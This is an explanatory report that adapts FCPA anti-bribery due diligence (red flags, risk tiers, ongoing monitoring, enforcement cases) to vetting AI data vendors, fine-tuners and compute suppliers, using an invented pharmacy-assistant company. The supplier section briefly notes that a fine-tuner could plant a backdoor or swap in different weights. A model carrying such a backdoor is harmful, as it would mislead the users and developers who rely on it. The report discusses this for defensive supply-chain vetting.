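# FCPA due diligence as a model for vetting and re-vetting AI suppliers: data vendors, fine-tuners and compute suppliers

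## What is due diligence under the FCPA, and which AI suppliers would it apply to?

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) is a 1977 United States law that forbids bribing foreign officials. Companies subject to it often do business abroad through third parties, such as sales agents, distributors and consultants, and can be liable for bribes those parties pay. Companies therefore investigate third parties before engaging them (initial due diligence) and keep checking them throughout the relationship (ongoing due diligence). Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on outside suppliers, for training data, specialised training of their models and computing power. These suppliers can change after a developer has approved them, and anti-bribery practice is one possible model for checking them again.

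### What the Act forbids and requires

*A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the law to the aftermath of Watergate. The SEC, which regulates the American stock market, had discovered that more than 400 US companies had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in bribes to win business overseas. Some kept slush funds for bribes and falsified their accounts to hide them. Congress responded by passing the FCPA, which bans such bribes and sets rules for how companies keep their accounts.

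The FCPA's bribery ban prohibits corruptly offering, paying, promising or authorising anything of value to a foreign official in order to win or keep business by influencing an official decision or securing an improper advantage. It applies to "issuers", which are American or foreign companies that list securities in the United States or must file reports with the SEC. It also applies to "domestic concerns" (US citizens, residents and businesses) and to anyone else who acts to further a bribe while on US territory. The U.S. Code section on issuers, *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, also covers their officers, directors, employees and agents.

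The accounting provisions require issuers to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail", and to maintain internal controls that give reasonable assurance that money moves only as management has authorised. In both cases, "reasonable" means the level that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. The books rule has no minimum amount, so recording even a small bribe as a consulting fee violates it. Prosecutors can also use the rule against a company when they cannot prove every element of bribery.

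The Department of Justice (DOJ) brings all the criminal cases, and the civil bribery cases against domestic concerns and foreign persons. The SEC brings civil cases against issuers and the people who act for them. An individual who wilfully breaks the bribery ban risks up to five years in prison, though federal enforcement has lately narrowed to matters of national security and economic competitiveness, according to the compliance vendor Oversight.

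### Payments through third parties

The Act bans paying officials, and it also bans paying "any person" while "knowing" that all or part of the money will go to an official. Without the second ban, a company could pay a well-connected consultant a generous commission and leave the bribery to the consultant. DOJ and SEC give the example of a French financial institution and an American investment firm that paid a sales agent more than $90 million in commissions to win business in Libya. The agent used some of the money to bribe senior Libyan officials, and state institutions placed about $3.66 billion with the two firms. Together, the firms paid roughly $600 million in penalties. According to Oversight, roughly 90% of FCPA enforcement matters involve intermediaries.

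Liability then depends largely on the word "knowing". Under the Act, a person knows a fact if they are aware of it or firmly believe it. Being aware of a high probability that the fact exists is also enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not. Congress added the high-probability test to address what it called the "head-in-the-sand" problem, in which a manager deliberately avoids finding out.

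The probability usually rises because of a red flag, a fact that suggests wrongdoing and that the company has to resolve before it goes on. For example, the agent's commission may be far above the going rate, or the contract may describe the services only vaguely. A foreign official may have insisted on a consultant who works in a different line of business and asks to be paid offshore.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered what counts as "knowing" in *USA v. Bourke* (2011), its opinion on one of the defendants in United States v. Kozeny. Viktor Kozeny, a promoter whom *Fortune* magazine had called the "Pirate of Prague", hoped to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatised it. He agreed to pay officials an "entry fee" of $8 million to $12 million and to give them two-thirds of the vouchers that bidders needed for the auction. Frederic Bourke,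 co-founder of the accessories company Dooney & Bourke, invested $7 million in a company through which he and other Americans bought into the scheme. The privatisation never happened. In 2009 a jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of lying to the FBI, and acquitted him of conspiring to launder money.

Prosecutors argued mainly that Bourke had known everything, citing testimony from Kozeny's lawyer that he had explained the arrangement to Bourke on a walk in Baku. Their fallback argument was conscious avoidance. The trial judge told the jury that, under this theory, Bourke had knowledge only if he suspected the bribes, realised that they were highly probable, and avoided confirming them so that he could deny knowing. He did not have knowledge if he "merely failed to learn the fact through negligence", or if he actually believed that the deal was legal.

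Bourke appealed, arguing in part that this instruction had let the jury convict him for carelessness. The Second Circuit disagreed, citing evidence that he had chosen to stay ignorant. He knew Kozeny's nickname and how common corruption was in Azerbaijan. He joined the boards of separate American companies, created to shield US investors from liability, and stayed off the board of the company that held the vouchers. His own attorney had warned him that he could not look the other way. On a taped call in May 1999, after the scheme had collapsed, he wondered aloud what an investor should do if a partner mentioned a bribe over dinner.

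The prosecution also called two people who had looked at the same deal for another prospective investor, Texas Pacific Group. One had travelled to Azerbaijan on the same trip as Bourke. The other, a lawyer, visited Kozeny's lawyer in Switzerland, reviewed the documents and read press coverage of Kozeny. The lawyer reported that the deal was "a dumb investment" because nobody could provide enough information about the other shareholders and there might be an FCPA problem. Texas Pacific did not invest. The court considered this evidence fair because Bourke had access to the same sources and never asked his attorneys to do the same work. The case offers an unusually clear comparison between an investor that did due diligence and one that did not.

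The case is a limited guide. Nobody can tell whether the jury concluded that Bourke knew or that he consciously avoided knowing, because much of the evidence for avoidance was also evidence of knowledge. The decision also binds only the courts of one federal circuit. The law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote in *Is "Conscious Avoidance" Sufficient To Establish Knowledge Under The FCPA?* (2012) that the answer "Depends Which Court You Ask".

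Because the bribery ban covers deliberate avoidance but not negligence, a company that never checks its agents, and so suspects nothing, is less exposed to liability than one that checks, finds a red flag and doesn't follow it up. For listed companies, the accounting provisions reduce this advantage, because the same carelessness may amount to a failure of internal controls. The rest of the pressure to check agents comes from outside the statute.

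### Statute and guidance

The FCPA itself does not require companies to vet third parties before hiring them or to vet them again later. Even its internal-controls provision prescribes no particular controls and leaves each company to design a system that fits its own business.

The stages come from the *Resource Guide*, which DOJ and SEC staff first published in 2012 and revised in July 2020. It advises companies to examine third parties according to the risk they pose and then conduct "some form of ongoing monitoring". The guide is expressly informal and non-binding. It creates no legally enforceable rights, and the SEC's commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it.

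Companies follow it anyway because, when a bribe comes to light, DOJ and SEC judge the company's compliance programme, meaning the policies, training and checks by which it tries to obey the law. They have "no formulaic requirements", but they ask whether the programme is well designed, applied in good faith with enough resources, and effective in practice. The answers help determine whether the company faces charges, how much it pays, and whether it must accept an outside monitor. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, an effective programme can take three points off the culpability score used to calculate a fine, unless the company unreasonably delayed reporting the offence.

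So a company that vets its agents poorly has not broken the bribery ban if no bribe is paid. If an agent does pay a bribe, the company may still be prosecuted despite excellent vetting, though it will be treated more leniently. The checks are voluntary, but companies have reason to make them because they can be liable for what third parties do, the knowledge standard penalises ignoring signs of bribery, and a serious effort may earn leniency. These incentives are a large part of what anyone adapting the FCPA to another field would need to copy.

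### An analogy with few predecessors

An AI supplier could make its customer liable under the FCPA only in the same way as any other supplier, for instance by bribing a foreign ministry for a permit on the customer's behalf. Selling bad data and tampering with a model are not bribery, so applying FCPA due diligence to AI suppliers is an argument by analogy. Nobody seems to have proposed the FCPA as a model for vetting them before.

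Others have made similar proposals. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends "know your supplier" practices, in which an organisation checks that every other company in its AI supply chain has adequate security, including against risks specific to AI data. Gözüküçük-Ugurlu, in *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, complains that most checks on vendors rest on "declarations and good faith" and calls for continuous monitoring, but concedes that a deep audit of every vendor would be impractically expensive. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Managing AI Risk* (2026), observes that many companies vet AI vendors under their ordinary vendor policies, although AI tools need their own due diligence. Writing on AI and anti-bribery is more often about using AI in anti-bribery work. For example, U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, describes companies that use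 AI to screen their third parties for bribery risk.

### Three kinds of supplier

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures how far the output is from what was wanted, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, repeating this a great many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Buyers cannot read weights the way an auditor reads a ledger, so they mostly have to run a model to find out what it does.

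Tarn is an invented American company with forty employees that makes an assistant to answer hospital pharmacists' questions about drug doses. It started from a model whose weights anyone can download. Its three suppliers, also invented, are Quill for data, Lathe for fine-tuning and Basalt for computing power. As a private US business, Tarn is a "domestic concern" under the FCPA, so the bribery ban applies to it but the accounting duties of listed companies do not.

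Quill is a data vendor, a company that collects, labels, writes or sells data for training or testing models. Real examples include Scale AI and Mercor. Each month Quill delivers several thousand questions about doses, with answers written by freelance pharmacists. It never handles Tarn's weights, but it sees Tarn's orders, which reveal what Tarn is building and where the assistant is weak. Quill can change anything in the data, even the decimal point in a dose, and can change who produces it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) attributes "significant indirect influence" to data providers even when they have no direct involvement with the model. That influence also lasts, because a wrong dose that the model has learned stays in the weights after Tarn deletes the file.

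Lathe is a fine-tuner. Tarn sends it the model and Quill's data, and Lathe trains the model on the data and sends back new weights. Lathe sees both in full and can change the model's behaviour directly, including by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. The result could also differ from what Tarn ordered for more innocent reasons. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) lists adapting a model to a new context, merging several models by averaging their weights, and training a model on another model's output. Lathe could do either of the last two to save time and still return something that looks like the job Tarn paid for.

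*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which the company that owns the base model supplies both the model and the computers for fine-tuning, and the customer supplies its own data and expertise. The customer then uses the finished model as an online service. If Tarn had chosen this arrangement, it might never have held the weights, and the provider would have held Tarn's data. A company that runs such a service also counts as a fine-tuner here.

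Basalt is a compute supplier and rents out chips in its data centre, as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure do on a vast scale. Its machines hold the weights and, once hospitals start using the assistant, the pharmacists' questions. How much of this Basalt can read depends on technical protections, but it controls the hardware, including which machines do the work, where they are and what low-level software they run. A dishonest or careless compute supplier could let someone copy or replace the weights, and it could also switch Tarn off.

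Real companies often combine these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to build a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, own or otherwise deal with one another. Many hold several roles at once, such as the cloud provider that also trains models and sells applications. Basalt might well offer fine-tuning, and Lathe might rent its machines from Basalt or from a company Tarn has never heard of. That company would be a fourth party, a supplier's supplier with which Tarn has no contract. The network would be little help in finding it, because private deals do not appear in public documents. Coverage is also thinnest around firms the size of Tarn, since the search began from 36 large model providers.

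When AI suppliers overlap, fault is also harder to place than in a bribery case, where there is a payment to trace. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) argues that risks from different suppliers can interact in an AI system and shape the result in ways that are hard to work out, whereas in other systems they may simply add up. If Tarn's assistant recommends ten times the right dose, the error may have begun in Quill's answers, Lathe may have trained too long on a handful of odd examples, or each may have made a slip that did damage only in combination with the other's.

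The "knowing" standard carries over more easily. Suppose Quill halves its price and doubles its output within a month. Tarn's purchasing manager realises that a chatbot very likely writes the answers now, but decides not to ask, so as to keep telling hospitals that pharmacists wrote them. That manager knows, under the test given to the jury in Kozeny. A manager who never compared the two invoices would only be negligent.

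## How do the first check and the later checks work in anti-bribery practice?

The *Resource Guide* from the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the SEC offers three principles for vetting third parties: a company should know who the third party is, know why it needs one, and keep monitoring it afterwards. DOJ's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) goes into more detail. It lists questions for prosecutors to ask about a company under investigation, and compliance departments read it as a description of what they should be doing. Neither agency has ever prescribed a vetting procedure, but together the two documents imply a fairly standard sequence of steps.

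### Before the contract

*Third parties and the FCPA*, a FenderBender article for the automotive trade, lists three aims of initial due diligence: to weed out people who are likely to pay bribes, to record how and why the company chose the third party, and to be able to show, if a bribe comes to light, that the company could not have known. The last two aims protect the company rather than prevent bribery, so a thick file is not in itself evidence of a careful investigation.

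The process begins with the business reason for hiring the third party. Whoever wants to hire it, usually someone in sales, has to explain what it will do, why the company needs it and how it became involved in the deal. The company also considers timing, because an agent who joins a week before a ministry picks the winning bid has had little time to do any honest work. If nobody can give a good reason, the company can stop there and avoid the cost of an investigation.

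Next, the third party fills in a questionnaire. A checklist from the Bureau of National Affairs (2017), adapted from work by lawyers at Gibson Dunn, covers whether the third party has a code of conduct, whether anyone has ever investigated it, its owners or its managers for possible crimes, and what fee it proposes. It also covers news reports of bribery, in English and in the local languages. The third party has a reason to make itself look good, so its answers are mainly useful as claims for the company vetting it to verify.

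With the answers in hand, the company assigns a risk tier, the class that determines how deeply and how often it will check. DOJ and the SEC suggest considering the country, the industry, the size and nature of the deal, how the third party earns its money, and how much contact the work involves with governments, including customs and immigration. One of their hypothetical cases concerns "Company A", a listed American company that wants a $50 million contract with a foreign immigration ministry and hires a local consultant to help win it. They find six reasons for closer scrutiny:

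- The country has a high risk of corruption.
- The deal is large and important to the company.
- The company has never used this consultant before.
- The consultant has strong ties to political leaders.
- The consultant will earn a success fee of 3% of the contract's value, on top of a monthly retainer.
- The contract describes the services only vaguely.

The tier then sets the depth of the investigation. For a low-risk office supplier, searching sanctions lists and the press for its name may be enough. For a medium-risk distributor, a company might also pull corporate records, identify the distributor's ultimate owners and call its references. High-risk third parties call for interviews, site visits and often an outside investigator. One American financial institution, preparing to invest alongside a state-owned entity in Shanghai, read Chinese government records, questioned people who knew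 the local property market, checked the entity's credit references, visited its offices and telephoned them under a pretext. It still did not discover that a Chinese official secretly owned nearly half of a company in the deal.

Once it has resolved any red flags, the company writes the contract. DOJ and the SEC recommend spelling out exactly what the third party will deliver, such as written status reports, because nobody can later check whether a consultant performed "advisory services". The contract should also include a promise to obey anti-corruption laws and an audit right, which lets the company inspect the third party's records. A consultant who is paid only if the company wins business has a strong motive to bribe, and prosecutors ask how the company weighed such incentives against the risk.

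The last step is approval, ideally by people whose bonuses do not depend on the deal. Company A's policy requires both its finance and compliance departments to sign off on a government transaction of this size. Prosecutors ask whether concerns from compliance have ever stopped or changed a deal, which is a difficult question for a company that has approved every third party it reviewed.

### The eight red flags

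DOJ and the SEC list eight common red flags for third parties in the *Resource Guide*. The first edition already had a similar list, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *FCPA Resource Guide Action Items* (2012) shows. The agencies give little explanation for most of the flags, but the usual reasoning is easy to reconstruct.

| Red flag | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| An excessive commission for an agent or consultant | The amount above the going rate may be the bribe. |
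| An unreasonably large discount for a distributor | The distributor can resell at the normal price and pay the bribe out of the difference. |
| A consulting agreement with only vaguely described services | There may be no real work, and nobody could tell whether the consultant had done any. |
| A consultant from a different line of business | The company may be buying connections rather than expertise. |
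| A third party related to, or closely associated with, the official | Money paid to the third party may end up with the official. |
| A third party who joined the deal because the official asked or insisted | The official may have chosen who will carry the bribe. |
| A third party that is merely an offshore shell company | Its real owners are hard to identify, and it probably has no staff to do the work. |
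| A request for payment to an offshore account | Someone may want to keep the money out of sight of the authorities at home. |

The discount is the least obvious item because the money for the bribe never passes through the company's accounts. If a company gives a distributor an extra 15% off, its books show only a sale at a lower price, whereas overpaying an agent leaves a record of an unusually large payment.

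None of the eight red flags proves bribery. DOJ and the SEC accept that a company may legally hire a consultant with close political connections, use a subcontractor whom the customer recommended, or employ a government official for work unrelated to the official's public job. A distributor may need a bigger discount because a particular project costs it more. To resolve a red flag, the company gets an explanation and then evidence for it, such as a breakdown of those extra costs. If the evidence is good, the company records it and goes ahead. Otherwise it can change the terms, for instance by refusing to pay offshore, or drop the third party. DOJ asks whether companies track the red flags they find and what they did about each one.

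### The Distributor and the Local Partner

The *Resource Guide* has a second version of the Company A story, in which the staff do much of this work and approve the deal anyway. Instead of a consultant, Company A uses a local distributor ("Distributor") with which it has often worked before and which introduced the project. Distributor says the standard discount will not cover its costs for warehousing, installation, marketing and training, and asks for a much larger one. It also says the ministry's procurement officials would strongly prefer Company A to hire a particular subcontractor, Local Partner, for the installation and training. Company A would therefore be paying both Distributor, through the larger discount, and Local Partner for many of the same services. One of Local Partner's principals ("Principal 1") is also an official in a different ministry.

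Company A's finance officer notices the double payment and asks for a meeting. Distributor and Principal 1 give vague, inconsistent justifications, and Principal 1 seems to know little about the industry. Over coffee, Distributor tells the sales executive in charge of the deal that the finance officer is naïve about "how business is done in my country".

The compliance officer hires an investigative firm, which reports that Distributor is reputable, capable and financially stable but has opened an offshore bank account for this transaction. Local Partner is two years old, has no experience in the field, and has also set up an offshore shell company and bank account. Principal 1 is a former college roommate of a senior official at the immigration ministry. When the compliance officer asks to meet Principal 1, the sales executive objects. The executive claims that the offshore arrangements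 are for tax purposes, says that what Local Partner does with its money "isn't our problem", and warns that Distributor and Local Partner will go to Company A's main competitor if the "harassment" continues.

The two officers share their doubts with each other but sign anyway. The sales executive has persuaded them that this is the region's most important contract, and that the detailed questionnaires and the contracts' anti-corruption promises make Distributor and Local Partner responsible for acting ethically. Company A wins the business six months later. The finance officer approves payments to Local Partner's offshore account on invoices that show no services, and the company records them as ordinary operating expenses. Distributor and Local Partner bribe several ministry officials, including the roommate, and the sales executive receives a large bonus and a kickback.

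DOJ and the SEC conclude that the sales executive is liable for bribery and accounting violations, and that Company A and other employees may be too. They say the two officers had "the correct instincts" but did incomplete due diligence, because both approved the deal knowing that nobody had answered their questions.

The questionnaires did not help because the people under suspicion filled them in, and someone willing to bribe a minister would presumably lie on a form. Such answers can reassure a company that has no other information, but by the time the deal was approved, Company A had evidence of the shell company, the offshore accounts and the roommate. That evidence arguably met the "knowing" standard, since the two officers had discussed their doubts with each other and would struggle to claim that they actually believed the deal was clean.

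The contract promises failed for a related reason. They may let Company A end the contract or sue Local Partner, but they do not bind prosecutors. In a guide for practitioners, Blume and Partridge (2024) list five grounds on which the government pursues companies over the acts of third parties: direct knowledge or participation, authorisation, agency, aiding and abetting, and conspiracy. Local Partner's promise to behave does not by itself remove any of these grounds.

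As a result, Company A was arguably worse off than if it had never investigated. The investigation was supposed to show that the company could not have known, but the resulting file showed what the compliance officer knew and when.

The agencies also say the officers could have asked for an economic justification for the discount and compared the payments with the work. They say Principal 1 could have confirmed having no role in the ministry's decision, notified both ministries of the arrangement, and certified that local law allowed it. The officers would have learned something if Principal 1 had refused, even though these steps could not have made Principal 1 honest.

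Company A had often used the distributor, and the background check was largely favourable. But this deal was different, and DOJ and the SEC advise a fresh check on each transaction even when earlier due diligence on the third party itself raised no red flags.

### After the contract

Ongoing due diligence begins with repeating the first investigation. The company sends the third party a new questionnaire, looks up its owners again and compares the results with the old file. The most important findings are differences, such as a new shareholder, a new bank account or a director who has taken a government job. How often the company does this depends on the third party's risk tier.

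Between these updates, many companies use software, sometimes daily, to screen the names of third parties and their owners against sanctions lists and news reports. Sanctions lists name people and companies with whom a government has restricted or banned business. Screening is cheap and catches public events quickly, but an agent who has just started paying bribes will not be on any list. Common names also produce false matches that someone has to rule out by hand.

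Payment review gets closer to the offence because it examines the money that could fund a bribe. Before paying, the company compares the invoice with the contract and asks for evidence of the work. DOJ and the SEC recommend confirming and documenting that the third party is doing the work the company pays it for and that the price is reasonable. This check alone could have stopped the payments to Local Partner. Over time, a reviewer can also look for patterns, such as commissions that rise just before a ministry awards its contracts.

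Audits go further, since they let the company's accountants examine the third party's own books to see what it did with the money. The Department of Justice asks whether a company has the right to examine third parties' books and accounts, and then whether it has ever used that right. It asks the second question because an audit is expensive and may offend a valued partner, so companies may be tempted to negotiate an audit clause and never use it.

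Companies train third parties on what the law prohibits, preferably in their own language and with examples from their own work. They also train their relationship managers, who deal with the third parties every week, on which signs to report. In the Company A story, Distributor made its revealing remark to the sales executive rather than to anyone in compliance.

Many companies also ask third parties to certify once a year that they have complied with the law and the contract. Like the questionnaire, a certification is the third party's own statement, so it reveals little by itself. But it reminds the third party of its obligations, and a false certification may give the company grounds to end the relationship.

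A trigger event, such as a new owner, a press report of an investigation or a request for an unusual discount, calls for a new check before the next scheduled update. The company's own acquisitions can also be triggers, because when it buys a business, it takes on that business's agents and distributors. DOJ and the SEC suggest re-evaluating them under the buyer's standards.

When a check finds a serious problem, the company can suspend payments while it investigates, and terminate the third party if the explanation is unsatisfactory. It then needs a record, because otherwise an office in one country may hire an agent that an office in another dismissed, or the same people may return under a new company name. Prosecutors ask whether the company keeps track of third parties that failed due diligence or that it terminated, and what it does to stop anyone from hiring them later. Recording owners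 and directors as well as company names helps the company recognize people who return under a new name.

### How the guidance moved towards the later checks

DOJ has put more emphasis on this second stage over time, mostly through small changes of wording. It issued the *Evaluation* in February 2017 and updated it in April 2019 and June 2020 (Mayer Brown, 2020). The topic's heading has been "Third Party Management" since the first edition (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ's Corporate Compliance Program Guidance Provides Succinct Resource for Companies*). But in April 2019 the sentence that sums up the topic still referred to a company's "third-party due diligence practices". The June 2020 update changed "due diligence" to "management" in that sentence (Department of Justice, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2020).

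DOJ made a more substantial change in the same revision by adding a question about whether a company manages third-party risks throughout the relationship or mainly at the start. It also began asking whether a company's periodic review of its overall risks is a "snapshot" or draws on continuous access to operational data. A company that vetted every agent thoroughly in 2015 and never checked them again would do badly on both questions.

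In September 2024 the Department of Justice added two more questions about third parties: whether the company's process allows it to review vendors in a timely manner, and how the company uses available data to evaluate a vendor's risk during the relationship. Most companies already hold such data in their payment systems. A company that failed to notice an agent's commissions tripling over two years now has to explain why it did not check its own records.

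With these revisions, DOJ only strengthened an existing expectation, because prosecutors were already assessing ongoing monitoring under the April 2019 edition. The questions indicate what prosecutors would like to see but don't measure how many companies do it.

The September 2024 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. DOJ's page for the *FCPA Resource Guide* still offers the July 2020 edition, with a December 2024 addendum about a law that prohibits foreign officials from demanding bribes.

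On 3 December 2026, however, the Department of Justice (2026) announced a separate memorandum on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI did. The memorandum creates no new legal obligations. DOJ also says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. The emphasis on records resembles anti-bribery practice, where companies may have to document why they approved a distributor.

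### What risk tiers save

All of this takes staff. A. Tysen Duva, the head of DOJ's Criminal Division, told a conference on third-party risk in October 2026 that boards and senior executives must approve ample resources for compliance (Appel 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). No company can investigate every caterer as thoroughly as a political consultant in a high-risk country, so companies use risk tiers to decide where to focus their time.

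The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a company has 1,000 third parties and repeats its due diligence on this schedule:

| Risk tier | Third parties | Hours per check | How often | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 20 | Every year | 1,000 |
| Medium | 250 | 6 | Every two years | 750 |
| Low | 700 | 1 | Every three years | About 233 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | **About 1,980** |

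If the company treated all 1,000 third parties as high risk, it would need 20,000 hours a year. At roughly 1,800 working hours per person, that is about eleven full-time employees, compared with just over one if the company tiers third parties by risk. With tiering, the 50 high-risk third parties make up 5% of the total and take up half the time. These figures leave out initial due diligence, audits and trigger events, so the real workload would be higher under either approach.

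DOJ and the SEC support this way of dividing the work. They may give a company credit for its programme even if it missed a violation in a low-risk area because it was concentrating on a riskier one. A company that did too little due diligence on a large, high-risk deal can expect less credit. In the 2024 revision of the *Evaluation*, DOJ shortened its questions on the subject to one general question about whether the company scrutinises greater risks more closely.

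The savings depend on where the company sets the boundaries between risk tiers. Moving 50 third parties from medium to high risk would add 850 hours a year, an increase of more than 40%. A compliance department with one employee therefore has a reason to rate a borderline distributor medium risk. A low-risk third party can also change owners the month after its check and keep its rating for almost three years unless screening or a trigger event reveals the change.

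Tarn, the invented maker of the pharmacists' assistant, has only three main suppliers, so it could spend 20 hours a year on each for a total of 60 hours. It has little need for tiers to save time, but its forty employees may not include anyone who knows how to examine a fine-tuned model or a data centre.

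## Does vetting third parties work, and how does it fail?

There is no reliable count of the bribes that third-party due diligence has prevented, because companies rarely publicise turning away a corrupt agent and a bribe that never happened leaves no case file. The available evidence is indirect. Authorities have counted the channels through which bribes were paid in the cases they punished, and have described some of the failures in detail. Researchers have tested audits in fields where they could measure the results themselves.

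### What the figures on intermediaries measure

Compliance vendors often cite the share of bribery cases that involve an intermediary, meaning a person or company that stands between the briber and the official. The OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that oversees an international convention against foreign bribery, put the share at three in four. It found an intermediary in 304 of 427 cases (71%) and none in 14%, and could not tell in the other 15%. Excluding the unclear cases raises the share to about 84%, so "three in four" is a fair summary.

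But "intermediary" covers more than the agents whom companies usually vet. Sales agents, distributors and brokers were the intermediaries in 41% of the 304 cases, or about 125, which is 29% of the total. Another 35% involved "corporate vehicles", which include local consulting firms and offshore companies that a company might well investigate, but also its own subsidiaries, which it controls. The OECD also counted each penalised person or company as a separate case, so a scheme with six defendants could appear six times.

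A follow-up study, the OECD's *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020), covered only penalties and settlements against companies between January 2014 and June 2018. It found intermediaries in 93 of 115 cases, or 81%.

The figure of roughly 90% for FCPA cases is harder to trace. *Beyond Periodic Audits*, Farooqi's white paper for the compliance vendor Oversight, supports it with a note that leads to an article on creating a community resource guide. The real source is probably another entry in the paper's reference list, a page on intermediaries at the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, which is a public database of FCPA cases. For most of its bribery statistics, the Clearinghouse groups related cases to avoid counting one scheme twice. Its data come from documents filed in enforcement cases, which may not mention every bribe.

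The share also varies by year. In *Third Parties*, Bishop and Leonard (2012) used a law firm's digest of cases to calculate that the share rose from 42% of FCPA enforcement actions in 2005 to 100% in 2011.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share with an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and Leonard | FCPA enforcement actions | 2005 and 2011 | 42% and 100% |
| OECD, first study | People and companies penalised in 17 countries | February 1999 to June 2014 | 71% |
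| OECD, second study | Penalties and settlements against companies | January 2014 to June 2018 | 81% |
| Farooqi | FCPA "enforcement matters" | Not stated | About 90% |

These figures give companies good reason to concentrate on third parties, but they cannot show whether vetting stops bribes. Suppose that, without any vetting, companies would pay 80 bribes through intermediaries and 20 directly. If vetting prevented 40 of the 80, intermediaries would still carry 40 of the remaining 60, so their share would fall only from 80% to 67%. Their share of enforcement cases could even rise if vetting also helped the authorities catch more of the remaining intermediaries. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare similar third parties that companies had and had not vetted, including those who never paid a bribe, whom enforcement records leave out.

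The first OECD study also looked at how companies discover bribery. Among 137 cases in which a company reported itself, 31% began with an internal audit, 28% with due diligence on a business it was buying or merging with, and 17% with a whistleblower. The study has no category for routine vetting of agents, although "internal audit" may include some of it, and an agent whom a company rejects never becomes a case to report. The high share for acquisitions still suggests that it helps when the reviewer is seeing the books for the first time, has its own money at stake and has no old friendships to protect.

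All of this evidence is also slow to arrive. Cases that ended in 2013 did so an average of 7.3 years after the last criminal act, so most of the conduct in the first study took place before DOJ and the SEC published their guide in 2012.

### How vetting fails

In the Shanghai property deal, the American bank Morgan Stanley checked thoroughly but depended on people who gave it false answers. It was investing with a state-owned entity that handled property for the city's Luwan District. The entity worked through two companies set up for the purpose, the second of which bought 12% of the project. To check these companies, the bank obtained a letter with bank account details from a Chinese official associated with the entity. An international law firm reviewed 50 documents from the companies' Canadian attorney, and the bank interviewed the attorney and the managers.

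This official's hidden stake was nearly half of the second company, or almost 6% of the project. According to the U.S. Department of Justice and Securities and Exchange Commission, the bank missed it largely because the official, the attorney and the bank's own executive in charge of the project all said that the state entity owned the whole company. Asking them more questions would hardly have helped. The bank needed proof of ownership from someone with no part in the deal, though such proof may not have existed.

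DOJ and the SEC took no action against the bank and present the case as an example of the benefits of a good compliance programme. The executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the internal-control rules and settled with the SEC. The programme protected the bank from prosecution but did not prevent the bribery.

Even when due diligence finds corruption, the outcome can depend on what the buyer does next. A listed company in California learned that a joint venture had made corrupt payments to win business, but still bought a majority stake. It introduced only half of its own controls, for fear that the full set would "choke the sales engine" and distract the sales staff. The payments continued, and the company was liable for violating the accounting provisions. Another company found similar corruption at a business it was buying, made sure that the government heard about it, cooperated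 with the investigation and brought the business under its own controls. DOJ and the SEC did not pursue the buyer, although the SEC acted against the acquired company and DOJ against a subsidiary.

Bribes can also continue for years as a series of unremarkable payments. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Month in a Minute* (2025), Liberty General Insurance, the Indian subsidiary of the American insurer Liberty Mutual, paid about $1.47 million to officials at state-owned banks from about 2017 to 2022. In return, the banks referred their customers to the insurer. Employees paid the bribes through intermediaries and recorded them as marketing expenses. The scheme involved six banks and brought in an estimated $9.2 million in revenue, including $4.7 million in profits, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Resolves First Corporate FCPA Case Following Enforcement Pause*.

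Liberty Mutual reported the bribes to DOJ in March 2024. In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute, and the company agreed to give up the $4.7 million. Its remedies included an analysis of the root causes and closer monitoring of payments to third parties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Liberty Mutual Resolution Shows Route to Declination and Roadmap for Compliance Investments*. The closer monitoring suggests that its earlier payment checks were weak, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone had vetted the intermediaries. In Morgan Lewis' *Liberty Mutual Resolution Gives First Look at Promised Path to Declinations* (2025), the lawyer Sandra Moser points out that a letter declining prosecution need not reveal details of the investigation or of the compliance changes. Other companies therefore learn less about how to prevent bribes than about the possible benefits of reporting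 them.

Companies may also learn little about whom to avoid. Forvis Mazars' *Anatomy of a bribe*, a consultancy's review of bribery cases, counted 24 that involved intermediaries with a history of misconduct, including six repeat offenders. Better screening might have caught some of them, but only if their history was public. DOJ and the SEC generally leave the names of bribe-paying intermediaries out of their settlements with companies, according to the law firm Foley. The agencies have a good reason, because people they haven't charged can't answer the accusation in court. Foley argues that preventing bribery should matter more. Under the current practice, an agent who has helped one company bribe a ministry can pass another company's name search.

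Vetting can also miss people whom the third party hires. According to JD Supra's *Letting Third Parties Do the Dirty Work*, executives at the technology company Cognizant pressed a third party to bribe an official in India, and the third party hired a consultant solely to pass on the money. Cognizant did no due diligence on the consultant. If the account is right, a check would have shown the compliance department what the executives already knew, that there was no legitimate need for a consultant. Prosecutors dropped their charges against two former executives in 2025, so no jury tested the allegations against them.

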